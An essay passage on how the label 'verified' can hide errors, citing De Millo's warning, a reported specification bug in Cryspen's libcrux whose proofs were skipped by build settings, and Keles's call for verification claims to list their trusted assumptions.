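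The problem can also grow, because people often take "verified" to mean "correct". De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" and still doesn't know how reliable the program is or what happens beyond the program's limits. They feared that such a programmer would remove safeguards, so that any failure would be massive. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for unexpected errors because "Runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs."

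A recent dispute over libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, shows how the label "verified" can hide a mistake. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) is a critic's account, published after Cryspen had written that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. One error it describes was in the specification of a step that expands compressed numbers. Rounding a division correctly requires first adding half the divisor, but the specification always added 1,664. With a divisor of 2, it turned 0 into 832 instead of 0.

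The library's code was correct, so trying to prove that it met the faulty specification should have failed. But according to Symbolic Software, the project's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them, while the documentation listed the module as fully verified. The error had been there since August 2024. Running the specification on the input 0 would also have revealed it.

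Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Keles also points out that a bug report is much easier to check than a claim of verification, because people can run the failing input, whereas to check the claim they have to read and understand the definitions and models it depends on.

Keles therefore wants every such claim to come with a list of what people still have to trust. The Ethereum Foundation's description of its project includes one, which names the theorem statements, the axioms, the tools that copy the program into Lean and, for anyone who runs a program there, Lean's runtime. A user of lean-zip with a similar list would have known that the proof did not rule out the runtime bug.
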